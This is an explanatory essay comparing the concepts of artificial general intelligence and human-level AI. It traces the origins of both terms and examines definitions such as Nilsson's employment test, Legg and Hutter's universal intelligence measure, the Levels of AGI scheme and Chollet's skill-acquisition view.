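# Artificial general intelligence and human-level intelligence: one concept or two?

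## The two terms and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of tasks rather than one kind, while human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people. Researchers, companies and journalists often use the two terms interchangeably, and a common current definition combines them. METR's *AGI*, a briefing note from an organisation that tests AI systems, describes AGI as a hypothetical system at least as capable as people at the great majority of cognitive, rather than physical, tasks. This definition includes both a range of tasks (most cognitive ones) and a standard of performance (human level). The two ideas entered the field by different routes.

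Three other terms appear alongside them. Narrow AI does one kind of task. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* gives as examples the systems that recommend TikTok videos and Amazon purchases, and those that make navigation decisions in driverless cars. "Strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, rather than just behave as if it had one. Searle rejected the claim, and other writers have since used the phrase for any very capable AI, whether or not it has a mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills.

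### Human-level AI, the older aim

The first AI researchers wanted machines that could do what people do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight" (quoted in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Scientific American, 2024). When such machines did not appear, the field turned to smaller problems.

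Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, described that turn in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). On his account, AI began with the general problem-solving abilities of humans as its main goal, then shifted towards what he called performance programs, whose competence was highly specialised. He thought another shift was beginning, back towards "general, humanlike competence", and he expected the new programs to use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. His phrase paired "general" with "humanlike" before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed.

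John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, complained in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that many people had mistakenly redefined the field because progress had been slow and there was pressure to exploit what researchers had already found. Some of the new definitions ruled out human-level AI because they left to humans parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself. In McCarthy's terms, these researchers had settled for a "bounded informatic situation", in which somebody has decided in advance which facts are relevant, whereas common sense has to work without that help.

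Neither man had yet offered a way to tell when a machine had reached the human level. In 2005, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with an unseen human and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces the passage. The test measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of jobs people ordinarily do for pay that machines can perform acceptably. Nilsson's sample, drawn from a public list of job classifications, included computer programmer, paralegal, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and he responded by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

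*What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Nilsson softened the test later in the same proposal. The softer version requires only that programs have the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, whether or not employers actually use them that way. This is a sensible change, since an employer may keep a human receptionist for reasons unrelated to what machines can do.

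A more important gap in the test here is that a collection of separate programs, one for each job on the list, would score as well as a single program that had learned them all. Nilsson recognised this and favoured general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do over special-purpose ones. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his argument at length. His preference adds a condition, generality, that counting jobs does not test.

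### "Artificial general intelligence" and its opposite

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which the University of Maryland physicist Mark Gubrud wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud was writing about the arms race that might follow if states could build weapons with self-replicating machines. He discussed AI because it could remove people from the production line, and a war machine that could run itself would not be limited by human fatigue, mistakes or resistance to being herded into senseless wars.

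Gubrud's definition had three parts. The systems would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed; they could acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge; and they would be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Two of the three parts use people as the measure, so the comparison with humans was there from the start. But the comparison was limited to whether the systems could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. Gubrud wrote that they need not be modelled on the brain, be conscious, or have any competence beyond what their application strictly required. He also did not expect them to stop, or even pause, at the human level. A machine that only reproduced human intelligence would outdo people, since it would not tire and its owners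 could copy it without a twenty-year education, and he thought it likely that real systems would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

Hardly anyone in AI noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and it spread only after it was coined a second time. *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes how that happened. Around 2002, Goertzel and fellow researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI and could not settle on a title. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would cause trouble. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He remembers the book as appearing in 2005, but Gil Press's *Artificial General Intelligence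 or AGI* (2024) gives 2007 and wrongly dates the term itself to that year, a decade after Gubrud's paper.

They turned down "strong AI" as a title, although the inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using the phrase for roughly what Goertzel had in mind. One objection was that Searle had given it a settled meaning in philosophy, about whether a machine has a mind. It also implied that existing systems were weak, which Goertzel thought both insulting and wrong. He called Deep Blue, for example, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, "a rather strong chess player".

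Deep Blue was also the standard example of what AGI was meant to be an alternative to. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers who felt that projects like Deep Blue had drawn the field into single tasks and away from broadly capable machines. Deep Blue played chess better than any human alive, but they objected that it did nothing else. Adams and colleagues likewise wrote that the system could not readily apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming by people. They made the same point about Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Moving Watson's technology to insurance or call-centre work would have meant reprogramming it, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person each time a new sort of task came up.

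So the opposite of "general" was "narrow", and a narrow system could far outperform people at its task. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's introduction fits this reading. As Press quotes it, AGI loosely means AI systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control and the ability to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. The definition does not mention people. The publisher's description of the book says Goertzel and Pennachin "christen" a body of work that had no name. It likewise distinguishes AGI from run-of-the-mill AI research by AGI's explicit focus on engineering general intelligence in the short term.

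The human level played a part in the term's origin. Goertzel describes the book as one about AI "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond". He also liked the echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide to the field, traces the concept to the same source. Psychologists developed that notion of general intelligence by measuring people. The founders of the term made breadth its defining feature and expected breadth to lead to the human level.

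Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term "artificial general intelligence" came into use and is now at the Hertie School in Berlin, remembers it as "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims, although many of those aims later helped advance machine intelligence.

### How the terms merged

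The two terms merged quickly, and some of the people who had promoted the newer one took part in the merger. In October 2009 a group that included Goertzel met at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap for the field. The resulting article, by Adams and colleagues, opens with the words "human-level artificial general intelligence (henceforth, AGI)", so "AGI" in the article means human-level AGI, although the letters don't stand for "human-level".

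Their reason was practical. The group needed a goal for its roadmap, but thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement of AGI was practically impossible because general intelligence varies so much even among humans. They looked instead for a high-level goal that everyone could accept and took Nilsson's, the automation of most of the tasks people perform for pay. A test for human-level AI thus became the target for AGI. This was natural because people were the only working example of broad intelligence, but the convenience of measuring against human performance does not make it part of what "general" means.

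Other writers treated the terms as equivalent without arguing for it. Foresight Institute wrote "AGI (= human-level AI)". MIRI introduced Nilsson's test as a definition of human-level AI, "what I've been calling AGI". Nilsson had used "human-level AI" and "strong AI" as alternatives, in a passage that Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes, although Searle had meant something else by "strong AI". By 2014, when Goertzel surveyed the field in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the aim was general intelligence comparable to that of humans and perhaps eventually greater.

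The meaning of AGI kept changing after that. Robots still failed at tasks like doing laundry and turning doorknobs, and Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. These definitions no longer covered some of the jobs on Nilsson's list, such as dishwasher and roofer's helper. OpenAI's 2018 charter kept his economic measure but set a higher standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that its model Astra had reached AGI or was close to it, the meaning had changed again. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who say AGI now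 mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. In the same article, Goertzel called the human level "an arbitrary point".

The term AGI now has financial consequences as well. Under an agreement of October 2025, Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must verify the declaration. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reported this and then asked how the experts would decide when "human-level intelligence" had been achieved, although the contract uses the term AGI. If the two differ, the panel could judge correctly whether OpenAI had reached human-level intelligence without settling whether it had reached AGI.

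### Three questions that the merger hides

Whether "AGI" and "human-level AI" mean the same thing is a separate question from whether they apply to the same systems. For example, "vertebrate with a heart" and "vertebrate with kidneys" differ in meaning, since a heart pumps blood and kidneys filter it, but they apply to exactly the same animals because every vertebrate that has one has the other. People had to dissect animals to learn this, because it doesn't follow from the definitions of the words.

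The term "AGI" is about how many kinds of task a system can do and "human-level AI" is about how it compares with people, but it could still turn out that every machine with enough breadth also matches people, and vice versa. Imagining a machine that is broad but well below human standard is enough to show that the meanings differ, just as we can imagine an animal with a heart and no kidneys even if none exists. Showing that the terms cover different systems requires a machine that exists or that somebody could build. The answer also depends on the definition used. Under METR's, any AGI is at human level by stipulation, while Goertzel and Pennachin's leaves the question open.

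It remains unclear which human traits "human level" covers. Besides solving problems, people feel sympathy and guilt, and they sometimes act on their moral judgments against their own interests. Gubrud included only the competences that the job strictly needed, and METR's definition covers only cognitive tasks. Bostrom included wisdom and social skills, but he was describing a level above the human one. Nilsson's list includes a marriage and family counsellor, and a machine might give couples excellent advice without caring about them. It would have reached the human level at that job if the standard covers only the advice, but not if the standard also requires caring.

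## AGI defined by the breadth of tasks a system can do

One way to distinguish AGI from human-level AI is to define AGI by breadth alone, so that a system counts as AGI if it can do enough different kinds of task, whether or not it does them as well as a person. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took roughly this position in 2023, when they argued that the best large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) were already AGI. Their evidence was that these models could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and learn a new task from a few examples. In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial, but objected that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct doesn't yet do those things well enough.

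Anyone who defines AGI by breadth has to decide what counts as doing a task, because a program that prints random text in reply to every request attempts all tasks without being able to do any of them. Researchers have judged this by the reward an agent collects, its rank among people, and how fast it learns.

### A measure with no people in it

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, went on to look for a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten definitions of human intelligence that psychologists had given and looked for what they had in common. Most of them described someone succeeding at something in surroundings they did not fully know in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals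 in a wide range of environments", and then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the agent, which is formally a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The agent can be a computer program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

The letter μ stands for an environment, which, like the agent, is a rule. It gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent will receive next. Rewards are numbers between 0 and 1, and they replace instructions because an agent may not understand language. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent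 agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment over its whole future. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. They also don't need to decide how to weigh immediate rewards against later ones, because the rewards in each environment already determine that.

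The sign Σ means that we add up the results over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Each environment μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description has a weight of about one in a billion. The weighted sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

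Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next, but a polynomial that fits all four numbers gives 58. An intelligence test marks 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that preferring the simple pattern is part of what we mean by intelligence. With their weights, agents that reason this way do better on average.

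Legg and Hutter's formula makes no reference to humans. It scores a system by the reward it earns across all computable environments, most of which no person has ever encountered. An IQ score, by contrast, places someone relative to other people. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and because new technology would keep shifting any average. They did not know how high people would score. Because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they thought people might have no more universal intelligence than some machine learning algorithms. If so, a machine could be more general than people in this sense and still be bad at most of what people do.

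The formula strongly favours breadth over depth. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a simple learner that keeps a table of its observations and actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten this learner repeats whichever action has brought the most reward so far, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it has the higher Υ because chess is only one environment, with a small weight. Deep Blue gets little reward in any other environment, while the simple learner can exploit some regularity in almost all of them.

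The measure has weaknesses, some of which its inventors pointed out. Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that Υ is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it. K also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But the weights depend on K exponentially, so a 20-bit translation program could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and conceded that nobody had found an elegant solution.

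*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This is a 2025 paper about making predictions and choosing treatments when data are missing, a situation in which the simplest assumption can easily be the wrong one. The disagreement matters because the weights do so much of the work. An infinite set of environments needs unequal weights of some kind, and different weights could put the same agents in a different order. (The unequal weights are also why the No Free Lunch theorem, a result about averages over all possible problems, does not refute the measure.)

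Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, criticise the presentation of universal intelligence as free of values. They argue that the concept of intelligence always carries assumptions about which abilities are desirable. Legg and Hutter can fairly answer that their weights favour no culture or species. But they still chose to give success in simple environments more weight than success in complicated ones, and someone who cares about medicine or farming has no obvious reason to accept that choice.

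For Legg and Hutter, emotion, consciousness and creativity matter only so far as they have a measurable effect on an agent's performance in some environment. An agent without feelings would have the same Υ as one with feelings if both earned the same rewards.

### Levels of AGI

Sixteen years later, Morris, Legg and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed a very different scheme, which measures systems against people. It rates them on two axes. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. They modelled the scheme on the standard levels of driving automation, so that people could discuss progress towards AGI without agreeing on a single threshold for it.

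Morris and colleagues chose the examples in the table in September 2023, so the last column describes that year's language models, not current ones.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
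| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. To rate a system's written English, for instance, we would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English, a harder standard than the average of everyone alive. A system is a Competent AGI if it reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging in mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris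 and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall.

The scheme covers only non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think physical skills make a system more general but are not necessary for AGI. They do require metacognitive abilities, which a system uses to manage its own thinking and learning. These include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They also mention theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, though psychologists don't always class it as metacognitive. They consider learning essential because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it.

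This definition depends on performance as well as breadth, since every level above zero compares the system with people. But it still separates AGI from human-level AI. An Emerging AGI handles a wide range of tasks about as well as an unskilled person, and much less well than adults who are good at them. Accepting the label "Emerging AGI" therefore means accepting that a system can be a kind of AGI without matching skilled people. Morris and colleagues add that most earlier definitions of AGI correspond best to the Competent level, so calling a system "AGI" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies the level.

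Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the way the scheme handles breadth. Depth has several grades, but breadth has only two columns, narrow and general. Siri can set alarms, answer questions and play music, and it sits in the same column as Deep Blue, which can only play chess. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees and that we need to know how general a system is in order to forecast its effects. Above a null level, for systems that can do nothing in any domain, they propose five:

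- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to close relatives of that task. AlphaGo is their example.
- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks with a common structure. They place Waymo's self-driving car here.
- G.3: it works successfully in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. They place ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet here.
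- G.4: it works successfully in most domains of human cognitive tasks.
- G.5: it can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

These levels fix the problem of the two columns, but they are vague about depth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the words "mastery" and "successfully" without saying how good a system must be. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher on autonomy and on the complexity of the goals it can pursue. Their two highest levels also take the list of tasks from human life, which Legg and Hutter avoided doing.

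### Why breadth needs a rule for combining scores

Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks a system must be able to do, or what proportion of them. They expected the proportion to be very high but below 100%, since we call individual people generally intelligent even though they fail at some tasks. These choices can determine which of two systems is more general.

Suppose we test two systems on five families of tasks, scored so that a typical adult gets 50 on each. System A scores 95, 95, 95, 20 and 10. System B scores 55 on all five. Which is broader?

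| Rule | System A | System B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 63 | 55 | A |
| Lowest score | 10 | 55 | B |
| Number of families above 50 | 3 | 5 | B |
| Number of families above 60 | 3 | 0 | A |

A's excellent results can make up for its failures if we use the mean, but not if we use the lowest score, because then a single weak family is enough to give a system a low result. Counting the families above 50 favours B, which is slightly better than a typical adult at everything, but the count favours A if we raise the standard to 60. So even if we define breadth as the number of tasks on which a system reaches a standard, we have to choose the standard before we can say which system is broader.

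The ranking also depends on how we divide tasks into families. If A's three strong families were algebra, geometry and calculus, we could reasonably merge them into one family called mathematics. A would then have scores of 95, 20 and 10, with a mean of about 42, and B would come first on the mean too, even though neither system had changed.

The published definitions have the same problem. Legg and Hutter's Υ is a weighted sum, so, like the mean, it lets strong results compensate for weak ones. If we weight the five families and split the weight on A's two weak ones evenly, A comes first only when its three strong families carry more than half of the total weight. Υ gives simpler environments more weight, so A's rank would depend on how simple the environments in each family are.

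To apply Morris and colleagues' levels, we can read the scores as percentiles of skilled adults, so A reaches the 95th percentile on 60% of the families. The ranking of A and B then depends on what proportion of tasks counts as "most tasks," which the definition leaves open. If a bare majority is enough, A is an Expert AGI and B is only a Competent one. If the proportion is 90%, B is still Competent but A falls below that level.

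I don't think any one of these rules can be correct for all purposes, because people want to know about breadth for different reasons.

An employer who can give each job to the system that does it best will care about A's three excellent results and send the other work elsewhere. Someone who plans to let one system handle whatever comes up unsupervised will care more about its worst result. But most people would do badly if judged by their lowest score, including a good doctor who is generally intelligent but cannot draw or carry a tune.

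*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind follow-up that Legg also co-wrote, divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It reports a profile showing where a system falls among a sample of adults on each faculty, but no overall AGI score like the one Hendrycks and colleagues compute. Its interpretation of these profiles is close to the lowest-score rule. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks, while a system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. On this interpretation, B is ahead of A. The paper leaves open how to combine the results of separate tests within a faculty, so the problem of combining scores remains at that level.

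### Learning new tasks instead of doing listed ones

We can't tell from B's five scores of 55 how it achieved them. Its developers may have trained it on millions of examples from each family, or it may have encountered all five for the first time last week. This difference is what matters to the AI researcher François Chollet. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some scope of tasks, and treats skill itself as merely the output of intelligence.

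The definition takes account of three things besides the system's final skill: its priors (the knowledge and structure it starts with), its experience (the practice or data it goes through), and generalisation difficulty (which reflects how far the new task departs from what the system has already met). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, a 2022 paper that adopts the definition, expresses it as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to acquire them. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and both reach a score of 55 on an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours of play and the other after a thousand. They are equally skilled at the game, but the one that needed ten hours is more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

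Chollet controls for priors and experience because developers can otherwise raise a system's skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, enough training data can produce high benchmark scores without any general capacity for reasoning. With unlimited data or built-in knowledge, a system could be very good at any number of tasks yet have almost no ability to deal with a new one.

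Learning was part of the idea of AGI from early on. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, in the fuller form that Burnell and colleagues quote, also requires a system to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. The roboticist Murray Shanahan's 2015 definition, one of nine that Morris and colleagues reviewed, describes AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning and distinguish being trainable for any task from being able to do many tasks specified beforehand.

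Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, given that the child learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. The adult is ahead if we judge by what each can do today, but the child may well be ahead if we judge by how quickly each learns something new. Legg and Hutter's own measure partly rewards learning, because an agent that works out its environment sooner has more time to collect reward. But the measure makes no deduction for knowledge that the agent's designers built in.

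Legg and Hutter's measure also makes no deduction for computing power. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against counting hardware, but not against Chollet's approach, which takes prior knowledge and practice into account. A student who solves a problem unaided has shown more intelligence than one who had already seen the answer, even if both write down the same solution.

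Intelligence may still involve more than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 paper, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that this is one way intelligence shows itself. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system needs one that already recognises many illnesses, so a fast learner that has not yet studied medicine would be no use to it. Chollet's definition is also hard to apply to a large language model, because judging how efficiently the model learned a task requires knowing how much related material was in its training data, which outsiders often cannot find out.

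### The bundle of narrow programs

A collection of narrow programs could pass Nilsson's employment test, and the same problem affects any definition that only counts tasks. We could write one program for each task on a list and add a switch that sends each request to the right program. If the list grew, we could write more programs. So passing a fixed list, however long, does not show that a system is general.

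Legg and Hutter raised the objection against Bringsjord and Schimanski, who had proposed calling an agent intelligent if it excels at all established and validated tests of human intelligence. A computer that did well on such tests might contain one algorithm for patterns of shapes, another for number sequences and a third for verbal analogies, and be next to useless at anything else. We can safely assume that a person taking an IQ test is not a collection of such algorithms, but we cannot assume this of a computer, so a computer's score is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same score from a person.

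The usual reply is that generality includes learning and transfer, which means using what was learned in one task to do another. A bundle of fixed programs can do neither. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. A tester can therefore detect such a bundle by setting a task its developers did not foresee.

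Morris and colleagues build this reply into their proposal for testing. They want a "living benchmark" that includes tests of learning and to which testers keep adding tasks. To show that a system is not an AGI at a given level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A pass is always provisional, because the system might still fail some untried task. But once testers have tried hard enough and failed to find such a task, any remaining gaps will probably be too specialised to matter in practice.

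Legg and Hutter's measure escapes the objection in a different way, because the agent is never told which environment it is in. A bundle's switch can't choose a program until the task has been identified, and here the agent has to identify it from observations and rewards, which is already a form of learning. One could still imagine a gigantic table that lists a good response to every possible history of events. The philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent works inside if it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Chollet would disagree, because although the table adjusts to feedback as a learner would, its makers supplied every response in advance. On his definition, it has great skill and very little intelligence.

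A system made of separate parts can still qualify as AGI. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, with all its built-in tools and modules, and note that the human brain has specialised modules too. It matters more who does the work when a new task arrives. If engineers have to write another program, they have supplied the generality. McCarthy similarly complained that some definitions of AI left part of the job to humans. This objection does not apply if the system writes the program itself or adapts an old one, because it has then learned the task.

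Some critics think that large language models are still not general. In his self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) says that making models bigger has produced only "broader narrow intelligence". He accepts that the models cover a great many tasks, but argues that people still have to adapt them to each new one by choosing prompts or retraining them. His point about retraining has some force, but the one about prompts is weaker, because giving a system instructions doesn't redesign it, and people also need instructions when they start a new job.

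The reply from learning is incomplete, because developers can also train a system specifically to do well on a test of learning. Chollet designed ARC, a set of puzzles, to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it has become another benchmark on which researchers compete for the top score. Developers could in principle train a system to be good at learning ARC-like puzzles and little else, and that ability would then be just one more program in the bundle.

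A tester also has to choose which new tasks a general system should be able to learn. No person learns everything equally easily, and there is no reason to expect a machine to. Chollet argues that intelligence is always relative to some scope of tasks, and that for general AI we should use human intelligence as the benchmark and give the machine similar starting knowledge. He defines intelligence by learning rather than doing, but he still relies on people to set the range of things worth learning.

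## Human level as the standard for AGI

Chollet uses people only as a benchmark for general AI. Many definitions go further and equate AGI with AI that matches people. To judge that claim, we need to know what matching people involves, and published definitions differ on which people to compare a machine with, at what work, with what help and at what cost.

### Which people, at what work, at what cost

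Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. The median estimate was an even chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. They defined it as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) repeats this definition. Taken literally, the standard is strange, because a typical human would practise law or fly an airliner badly. It makes more sense to compare the machine with a typical member of each profession, which is how Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) interpret the definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND.

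OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom do, because its autonomous systems must outperform humans rather than equal them. The charter also refers to "most economically valuable work" rather than most professions. Suppose a system outperformed people in all the best-paid jobs, and these made up 30% of professions but 55% of all wages. It would outperform people at most work measured by value, but not in most professions. The charter doesn't specify how to count. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* used a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy.

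Some forecasters use a stricter standard, top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). A TED-AI system matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to new situations. Sarma and colleagues trace the standard to Ryan Greenblatt's work in 2024.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at using them. They test for abilities that educated individuals often have, not for the combined knowledge of all educated people, and they describe their subject as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI".

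A single person could hope to meet only one of these standards, that of the well-educated adult. Nobody can do most professions even passably, or equal the best lawyer, chemist and translator all at once. A machine that reached the "human level" in either of these senses would be far more capable than any individual human. Humanity as a whole is an even higher standard, since people working together run hospitals and build up sciences that no individual could master.

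Some definitions also require machines to cost less than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers, defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that did a lawyer's work perfectly for ten times a lawyer's fee would fail this test, although Müller and Bostrom's definition sets no limit on cost. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, discusses a similar standard, on which you would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job. He thought AI had clearly not reached it at the time of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks better and more affordably than people. They leave money out of their definition of AGI because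 a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

It is also unclear which tools the human and the machine may use. An accountant works with a spreadsheet and can look up the tax code, so we could compare the machine with an accountant who has these tools or with one who doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of letting the machine use tools. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness, for example by searching a database because its own recall is unreliable. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, instead requires an AGI to perform measurably better with tools than without them.

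Four imaginary systems show how much these choices matter:

- The all-round worker is as good as a typical worker in 60% of professions, including manual ones, but no better.
- The remote expert equals the best professionals at every cognitive task but has no body.
- The costly genius outperforms everyone at every task, including manual ones, but costs ten times as much as a human worker.
- The new graduate has all the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult but no training for any profession.

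| System | Müller and Bostrom | OpenAI's charter | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | TED-AI | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-round worker | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Remote expert | Depends how many professions are manual | Depends how much valuable work is manual | No | Yes | Yes |
| Costly genius | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New graduate | No | No | No | No | Yes |

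It is unclear whether the all-round worker meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because success at a job doesn't show which abilities produced it. The new graduate could presumably learn a profession, as human graduates do, but it cannot yet do the work the other definitions require.

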